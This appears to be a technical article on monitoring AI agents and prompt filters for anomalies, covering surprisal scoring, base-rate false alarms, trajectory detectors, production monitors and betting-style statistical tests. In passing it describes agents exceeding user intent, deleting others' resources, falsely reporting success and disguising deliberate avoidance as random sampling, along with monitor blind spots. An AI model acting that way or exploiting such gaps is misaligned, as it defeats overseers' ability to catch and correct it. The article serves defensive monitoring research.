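### Harm or a different kind of text

T3's safe examples are mostly requests to an assistant and conversations with one, while many of its harmful examples are social media posts. The table shows how one version of T3 performed on different kinds of harmful text.

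| Harmful data | Kind of text | AUROC | Reported false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Tweets | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| Davidson | Tweets | 0.991 | 3.5% |
| AdvBench | Instructions | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| HarmBench | Instructions | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| BeaverTails | Questions to an assistant | 0.608 | 87.6% |
| XSTest | Short questions | 0.580 | 87.6% |

A detector that recognised tweets and had no information about harm could do almost as well on the first two rows. Counting how many harmless tweets T3 flags would check for this, but the safe half of each test came from the same general collection. The results on programming have the same weakness. T3 detected harmful requests about code with an AUROC of 0.995, but the test compared them with general safe prompts rather than harmless requests about code. The missing comparison matters because code caused some of the false alarms in perplexity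 filters.

T3 still scored 0.958 on AdvBench, which consists of instructions, like much of the safe data, so differences between data sets don't fully explain its results. OR-Bench is a fairer test because its safe and harmful prompts come from the same benchmark, and the safe ones are deliberately close to sensitive subjects. After learning from 3,500 of these safe prompts, two versions of T3 reached AUROCs of 0.911 and 0.934, with reported false positive rates of 22% and 25%. Llama Guard, a classifier trained on harmful examples, had a lower AUROC (0.891) but also a lower reported false positive rate (15%).

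In the hardest test, the researchers treated the preferred answers in a collection of human judgements as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. No method did much better than chance. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of offensive language in the safe half, and note that the two answers in a pair were often almost identical. Part of the near-perfect score on tweets is therefore probably due to the kind of text, though the published tests are not enough to tell how much.

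### Unusual is not the same as harmful

Li and colleagues, who tried to recognise dogs with a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, argue that detectors based on distance measure the wrong thing. These detectors measure how far an input's features are from those seen in training, which is different from whether the input comes from another source.

One of their experiments shows why this is hard to fix. It used features from four image classifiers to separate ImageNet from other image collections. Keeping only the features that best distinguished one outside collection improved detection of that collection by more than 10 percentage points on average, but could make the detector worse at recognising others. Prompts probably pose the same problem. Safe examples alone are not enough to show which directions in an embedding space correspond to harm and which to language, subject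 or style.

Better measurement of unusualness would not be enough for a safety monitor to identify harmful prompts, because even a prompt that really does come from a new source may be harmless. A question in Welsh, a pasted key or a page of code in an obscure programming language can be far from the reference prompts, while a harmful request can be close to them.

Suppose 100 out of 100,000 prompts are harmful, and a monitor identifies unusual prompts without error. If 60% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the harmless ones are unusual, the monitor raises 60 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, so about 3% of its alarms are real. A classifier trained on examples of harm could review these 2,058 prompts with little compute. It would find the other 40 harmful prompts only if it also checked the 97,942 that the monitor didn't flag.

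## Monitoring what an agent does

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by running commands, editing files and calling other programs. A monitor can read the record of these steps and the prompt that started them. Two harmless runs of the same task rarely produce the same record, because the model samples its words at random, the environment returns different results, and the computer generates new identifiers, timestamps and file names each time.

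### Where the randomness comes from

Let aₜ be the agent's action at step *t*, and oₜ the environment's reply, such as an error message or a web page. The surprisal of the whole record splits into two sums:

log₂(1/*p*(record)) = Σ log₂(1/*p*(aₜ | earlier record)) + Σ log₂(1/*p*(oₜ | earlier record)).

Scoring the two sums separately helps because replies are often longer and less predictable than actions. Suppose the total surprisal of a session's replies has a standard deviation of 500 bits, and that of its actions has a standard deviation of 10 bits. An action with 50 bits of excess surprisal raises the actions' total by five standard deviations, but the combined total by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

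A monitor that scores only the agent's actions can still use the environment's replies as context. For example, retrying a command is predictable after a timeout. Scoring only actions also avoids the noisy-television problem, because an unpredictable reply adds nothing to the score. But the monitor will miss faults in the environment, such as a database that starts returning another customer's records.

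The agent's sampling adds surprisal too. If four commands would do the job equally well and the agent picks one at random, the choice has a surprisal of 2 bits, which is not evidence of a problem. A monitor with access to the agent's probabilities can subtract this entropy, but it can't tell from those probabilities that the agent has learned a bad habit. If the agent gives a probability of 0.9 to deleting a database, the deletion has a surprisal of only 0.15 bits. Under a separate model trained on ordinary runs, the same deletion might have a probability of one in 10,000 and a surprisal of 13.3 bits.

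Identifiers are harder to handle. Suppose an agent finishes its work by deleting a container, a temporary workspace whose name is 32 random hexadecimal digits. It might delete its own container, delete another user's container that it saw in a listing, or invent a name. The table gives illustrative surprisals for the name in each case, assuming the agent has not used that name in an earlier command.

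| What the monitor reads | Agent's own container (bits) | Another user's container (bits) | Invented name (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and replies | 0.06 | 10 | 135 |
| Commands only | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Commands and replies, with one placeholder for all names | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the monitor's context includes the replies, copying the expected name produces almost no surprise, and the other two cases stand out. Masking every name with the same placeholder removes the evidence along with the false alarms, as it would for access tokens. A better mask numbers the names in order of appearance, so the monitor can distinguish deleting the first container from deleting the seventh, though it still hides the digits in the names.

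Some designers deliberately hide tool outputs from the monitor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding-agent monitor that reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. This protects the monitor from instructions planted in tool outputs. Anthropic acknowledges that if the user never named "job abc123", the monitor cannot determine whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

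### What system calls taught

Security researchers faced similar choices in the 1990s with system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) built a database of which calls followed which within a short window during normal runs. They scored a new run by the share of its pairs of calls that were missing from the database. In their worked example, changing one call in a sequence of eight produced 4 mismatches out of a possible 18.

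The researchers applied the method to sendmail, a mail-delivery program, using 112 test messages that covered its normal uses. These messages produced more than 1.5 million calls but only about 1,500 distinct database entries. With a window of six calls, successful break-ins through sendmail had mismatch rates between 0.3% and 4.2%. Normal runs had no mismatches, but this does not give a false positive rate, because the researchers had added every mismatch from their normal messages to the database.

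The database left out the details of each call, including file names, and this removed most of the arbitrary content. The lowest rate, 0.3%, was for an attack that used an emailed file to overwrite another file on the victim's machine. The name of the overwritten file would probably have been a clearer sign of the attack than the order of the calls. Forrest and colleagues warned that some intrusions might show up only in aspects of behaviour they had left out.

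Lee and Xiang, in *Information-Theoretic Measures for Anomaly Detection* (2001), looked for a way to judge in advance whether a log was regular enough to model. They used conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the next event given the events before it:

H(X|Y) = Σ *p*(x, y) log₂(1/*p*(x|y)).

When the window of sendmail's calls grew from 3 to 19, conditional entropy fell, and so did the error rate of a classifier that predicted the next call. An engineer could therefore use conditional entropy to choose a window length without building a detector for each length.

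Lee and Xiang then added information about the file that each call used. Many of these were temporary files, whose full names would have made the data "very irregular", so they recorded only whether the file was in a system directory, a user's directory or somewhere else. This slightly reduced the classifier's errors. An agent monitor could also record only the type of directory, which would leave out the random part of a file's name but still show when the agent starts reading system files.

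Estimates of conditional entropy can be too low when a log contains random fields. In 1,000 windows of 20 fair coin tosses, almost every sequence of the first 19 tosses occurs only once, so the twentieth toss appears to follow from them. The estimated conditional entropy is close to zero, although the true value is 1 bit. Measuring errors on new data, as Lee and Xiang also did, would reveal the mistake.

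### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are incidents, and a monitor has a false positive rate of 1%. The monitor raises about 10,000 false alarms a day. Even if it catches all ten incidents, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small network that generates a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. If the detector catches every intrusive record and flags one normal record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusive records, the figure drops to 58%. But if it flags one normal record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real, even if it catches every intrusive record. Axelsson expected that security officers would learn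 to ignore the alarms if most were false.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports this expectation. While 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent, the researchers replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but real users also approve 97% of permission requests.

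Evaluating sessions rather than single actions can reduce alarms, depending on how the monitor combines its evidence. Suppose the million actions come from 10,000 sessions of 100 actions each. A monitor that scores each session as a whole, with a false positive rate of 1%, raises about 100 false alarms a day. A monitor that flags a session whenever any single action looks suspicious raises far more, because long sessions are more likely to contain an unusual action by chance.

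### Scoring whole runs

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) compared several ways of scoring an agent's complete list of steps. The normal data were 6,767 runs from two public collections. To make anomalies, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three unsuitable steps into other normal runs, such as closing the music app in the middle of a music search. The synthetic part of the test set contained 1,000 normal runs and 836 anomalous ones.

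The simplest method embedded each step of a run and averaged the embeddings. Three standard anomaly detectors applied to these averages reached an F1 score of at most 0.69, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of anomalies caught). Flagging every run would have scored 0.63, and two of the three detectors did worse. Averaging dilutes a few odd steps, just as it hid a single house number in a batch of photographs.

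A second method trained the embeddings so that each task lay close to its own run and far from other runs. This raised F1 to about 0.82, but it still ignored the order of the steps. Trajectory Guard itself reads the steps in order with a recurrent network, which compresses the run into 128 numbers and tries to reconstruct it. Training minimises

matching loss + 0.5 × reconstruction loss,

where the first term penalises runs that don't suit their task and the second penalises runs whose steps are hard to reconstruct. On a validation set, matching alone scored 0.82, reconstruction alone 0.75, and the two together 0.92.

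The full model also scored 0.92 on the synthetic test (0.88 on one collection and 0.94 on the other). Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 5% of normal runs. It caught 86% and 92% of the failures in two outside collections, but its false positive rate there can't be measured because they contained no normal runs. Some of its success may be due to run length, because inserting steps makes a run longer, and Advani reports that long normal runs are harder to reconstruct.

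Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, wanted to find the faulty step as well, so that the agent could return to the point before the error and try again. They altered one step in a successful run and had a language model continue from there. This gave them 63,484 runs, half normal and half anomalous, covering three kinds of fault:

- The agent fails because of bad reasoning or a wrong action.
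- It succeeds but wastes steps, for example by going round in a loop.
- It carries on when the task is impossible or already finished.

Loops are a form of unexpected regularity. Once an agent has repeated the same two commands several times, another repetition is easy to predict, so a monitor that flags high surprisal would not flag it. TrajAD is a four-billion-parameter language model trained on labelled examples of such faults. It reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for normal and anomalous runs) of 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without this training.

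Locating the fault was harder. TrajAD identified the right step and gave a roughly matching description of the error in 53.75% of cases, compared with less than 10% for the untrained models. The description matters because models could often get the step number right without identifying the error. The untrained models had at most eight billion parameters, so this does not show how well today's largest models would do.

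To test whether TrajAD had learned only patterns specific to particular tasks, Liu and colleagues trained a version without any tasks set in simulated physical environments, then tested it on those tasks. Its macro-F1 was 83.1%, almost the same as with full training, but its success at locating faults fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. If the published precision and recall for the main test refer to anomalous runs, TrajAD flagged about 17% of the normal runs in that test, far too many for an alarm that goes to a person.

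Some failures leave a record in which every line looks ordinary. An agent's report of success at the end of a task is very predictable, even if the task failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined such false reports in 11,755 runs. Classifiers based on weighted word counts detected them with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.95 on two benchmarks. With the same amount of human review, the classifiers found four to eight times as many false reports as the best language model judge. For high-stakes uses, the paper recommends checking the agent's report against the state of the environment.

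### False positive rates in practice

Many agent monitors avoid false alarms from expected randomness by checking actions against a policy instead of measuring how improbable they are. A new random identifier does not break a rule, so it should not cause an alarm. But vague rules can also cause false alarms. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested such monitors on 2,643 synthetic tool calls and 28 rules. Adding examples of what each rule did and did not cover cut one model's interruptions of 252 harmless actions from 30.6% to 4.8%. Its recall rose from 89.3% to 98.2%.

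A high share of incidents in a test can also make a monitor look more practical than it is. *StepShield* (2026) reports a language-model judge with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false positive rate. About 60% of the judge's alarms were correct in the test set, where 8.1% of cases were incidents, a base rate the paper calls realistic. At the same recall and false positive rate, but with ten incidents per million actions, only about one alarm in 5,900 would be correct.

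Two companies have published figures for monitors they use on real work. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at length about whatever the first flags. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's monitor, which reviews only actions that would take the agent outside its sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. The table scales the published figures to a million actions.

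| Monitor | What the rate counts | Rate | Per million actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first stage | Harmless actions flagged | 8.5% | 85,000 |
| Claude Code, both stages | Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% | 4,000 |
| Auto-review | All actions denied, rightly or wrongly | 0.07% | 700 |

The rates come from different agents doing different work, so they do not show which monitor is better. Trębacz and colleagues do not report how many denials were mistakes, so the last row is not a false positive rate. In their snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the monitor approved 713 of the other 720.

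The second stage of Anthropic's monitor removes most false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Auto-review correctly denied 90.3% of comparable cases, but those were synthetic.

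At ten incidents per million actions, even with a false positive rate of 0.4%, only about one alarm in 480 would be correct. Anthropic makes this tolerable by making false alarms less disruptive. A blocked agent is told the reason and tries another approach, and the system escalates to a person only after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. If mistaken denials were independent, the chance of three in a row would be about one in 16 million. In practice such runs will be more common, because an agent that needs a wrongly blocked command will probably try something similar.

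A monitor that reads whole conversations afterwards can raise far fewer alarms. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's internal monitor covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, or at most about one per 10,000 sessions. Many of these came from deliberate tests, and no conversation triggered the highest alert level. However, no one has independently counted the cases the monitor missed.

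### Adding up weak evidence

An agent can go wrong gradually, through actions that each look only slightly odd. Suppose a faulty agent's actions average 0.5 bits of excess surprisal, with a standard deviation of 2 bits. A single action is almost no evidence of a fault. After 100 actions, the expected total is 50 bits, with a standard deviation of 20. After 400, the expected total is 200 bits with a standard deviation of 40, which puts it five standard deviations above zero.

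If the fault begins late in a long run, the earlier normal actions add noise to the total. A running sum that resets at zero reduces this problem:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k),

where eₜ is the excess surprisal of the latest action and *k* is a small allowance. With *k* = 0.25, normal actions pull the sum towards zero, while the faulty agent raises it by about 25 bits per 100 actions. A second sum with the signs of eₜ reversed would detect a run that is slightly too predictable.

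Checking a total after every action also makes false alarms more likely. A cut-off that gives a 5% chance of a false alarm in one check gives a much higher chance over hundreds of checks. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this on automated judges that score the output of language models. A standard test repeated over a moving window raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams in one data set and 67% in another. A calibrated running sum reduced these rates to 8% and 3%, but it detected one subtle change only 8% and 40% of the time.

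The method that did best in that comparison treats monitoring as a series of bets against the hypothesis that all is well. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes it at each step. The bets must be fair or unfavourable, meaning that if all is well, the stake is multiplied by at most 1 on average, whatever has happened so far. The multiplier at each step is called an e-value, and the monitor's money after *t* steps is their product:

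Mₜ = E₁ × E₂ × … × Eₜ.

By Ville's inequality, the chance that Mₜ ever reaches 1/α on a normal run is at most α. For α = 1%, the monitor raises an alarm when its money reaches 100. If more than 1% of normal runs reached 100, a gambler who stopped at that point would finish with more than one unit on average, which is impossible with such bets. On a log scale, this extends the 2^(−c) bound on randomness deficiency to every moment of a run at once. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) gives the general definitions, and *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains why ordinary p-values lose their guarantee if someone looks at the data to decide when to stop.

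*E-valuator* (2025) applies the idea to agents. A verifier, usually another model, scores the run after each step, and the monitor's money is the likelihood ratio

Mₜ = *p*₀(s₁, …, sₜ) / *p*₁(s₁, …, sₜ),

where *p*₀ describes the scores of unsuccessful runs and *p*₁ those of successful ones. Suppose a low score occurs independently at 10% of the steps in successful runs and 30% of the steps in unsuccessful ones. Each low score multiplies the money by 3, and every other score multiplies it by 0.78. In an unsuccessful run, the money reaches 100 after about 30 steps on average. For the 10,000 daily sessions above, this cut-off allows at most 100 false alarms a day on average, however long the sessions are. Raising the cut-off to 10,000 allows at most one and takes about twice as many steps.

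The guarantee is exact only if *p*₁ is correct, but engineers estimate it from past runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes an alternative that sets the cut-off from a sample of successful runs. This method usually detects more failures, but its limit on false alarms holds only with high probability over the choice of sample.

A long normal stretch also uses up the monitor's money. In the example above, 100 normal steps reduce it to about one 110,000th of a unit, so a fault that begins at step 101 takes about 106 steps to detect instead of 30. E-detectors, which *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) mentions, deal with this by starting a new bet at every step and adding up the results. They limit the average rate of false alarms rather than the chance of ever having one.

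Conformal p-values provide fair bets without a model of normal scores. The monitor ranks the suspicion score of a new session among the scores of *n* normal ones:

*p* = (1 + number of normal scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

If 4 of 999 normal sessions scored at least as high as the new one, *p* is 5/1,000. When the new session comes from the same source as the others, the chance of a *p* this low is at most 0.5%, whatever the scores measure. With *n* normal sessions, the smallest possible *p* is 1/(*n* + 1), so a false positive rate of one in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 of them. The method also assumes that the order of the items doesn't matter, which is more reasonable for separate sessions than for successive actions. An update to the agent breaks this assumption in both cases.

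A monitor can accumulate this evidence by multiplying together each session's bet, E = 1/(2√*p*), which averages 1 if *p* is uniform between 0 and 1. A session with *p* = 0.04 multiplies the product by 2.5, and one with *p* = 0.25 leaves it unchanged. Ten sessions in a row with *p* = 0.04 would raise it from 1 to about 9,500, although none would be remarkable alone. The monitor has to rank each session among all the earlier ones and break ties at random, which makes the p-values independent, for the product to keep its guarantee.

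### Random choices that are too regular

Suppose an auditor tells an agent to check 1,000 files by opening them at random, with repeats allowed. The files are in ten folders of 100. The agent opens file after file but never one from the payments folder.

Under a uniform forecast, each choice has a surprisal of 9.97 bits. As with the access token, none of this is excess, so a running sum of excess surprisal does not change. Each action is also permitted, so a policy monitor would not block it. The evidence is the pattern of folders across choices. The chance that 60 random choices all avoid one particular folder is 0.9⁶⁰, or about one in 560.

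A betting monitor can look for this pattern directly by betting that the agent always avoids the payments folder. Each file from another folder then multiplies the monitor's money by 10/9, and a single payments file reduces it to zero. The bet is fair because the multiplier averages 0.9 × 10/9 = 1 under random choice. The table shows how many files the agent can open before the monitor's money reaches 100 units and the alarm sounds, if the agent opens files from every folder except payments.

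| Bet | Multiplier for a file from elsewhere | Multiplier for a file from the avoided folder | Files before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always avoids payments | 1.11 | 0 | 44 |
| Always avoids one folder, not known in advance | 1.11 | 0 | 66 |
| Opens one folder only 1% of the time, not known in advance | 1.10 | 0.1 | 73 |

In the last two rows, the monitor divides its money equally among ten bets, one per folder. The third bet is slightly slower but survives an occasional visit to the avoided folder. An engineer has to choose the bets before seeing the data, as with the codes used for randomness deficiency.

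The alarm is strong evidence that the choices are not uniform, but language models often fail to choose uniformly for harmless reasons. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) asked models for random integers from −10 to 10 and found that most of them favoured ±3 and ±7. One model chose almost uniformly when asked in English but gave the same number every time when asked in Chinese. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) collected 1,000 supposedly random strings from each of several models, and every model's mix of characters differed significantly from uniform.

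Suppose an honest agent has a habit of this kind and opens payments files only 2% of the time. There is a 26% chance that none of the first 66 files it opens is a payments file. An agent deliberately avoiding those files would be certain to produce the same result. The evidence therefore favors deliberate avoidance over the harmless habit by less than 4 to 1, even though it favors avoidance over uniform choice by about 1,000 to 1.

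The auditor could distinguish a habit from deliberate avoidance by repeating the task on copies of the files with the folder names and positions shuffled. If the agent keeps neglecting whichever folder has a certain name or position, a sampling habit is the likely cause. If it neglects the payment records whatever their folder's name or position, their content is affecting its choices.

The copies must use the same procedure as the original task. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) points out that a test in which a model writes all its samples in one response cannot show whether it can sample independently. An agent may balance its choices if it can see the earlier ones, but it cannot do so if it makes each choice in a fresh session.

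A simpler solution is to take the choice away from the language model. Letting it write its own sampling code may not be enough. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found strong biases even when Gemini models used Python's random-number generator, possibly because the tool set the generator's seed (its starting value). Telling the models to use the current time as the seed helped, but not all of them did so reliably.

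If the auditor supplies the seed and the sampling program, the monitor can run the same program and predict every file. The entropy of each choice falls from 9.97 bits to zero, and the monitor can raise an alarm at the first file the agent skips or replaces.
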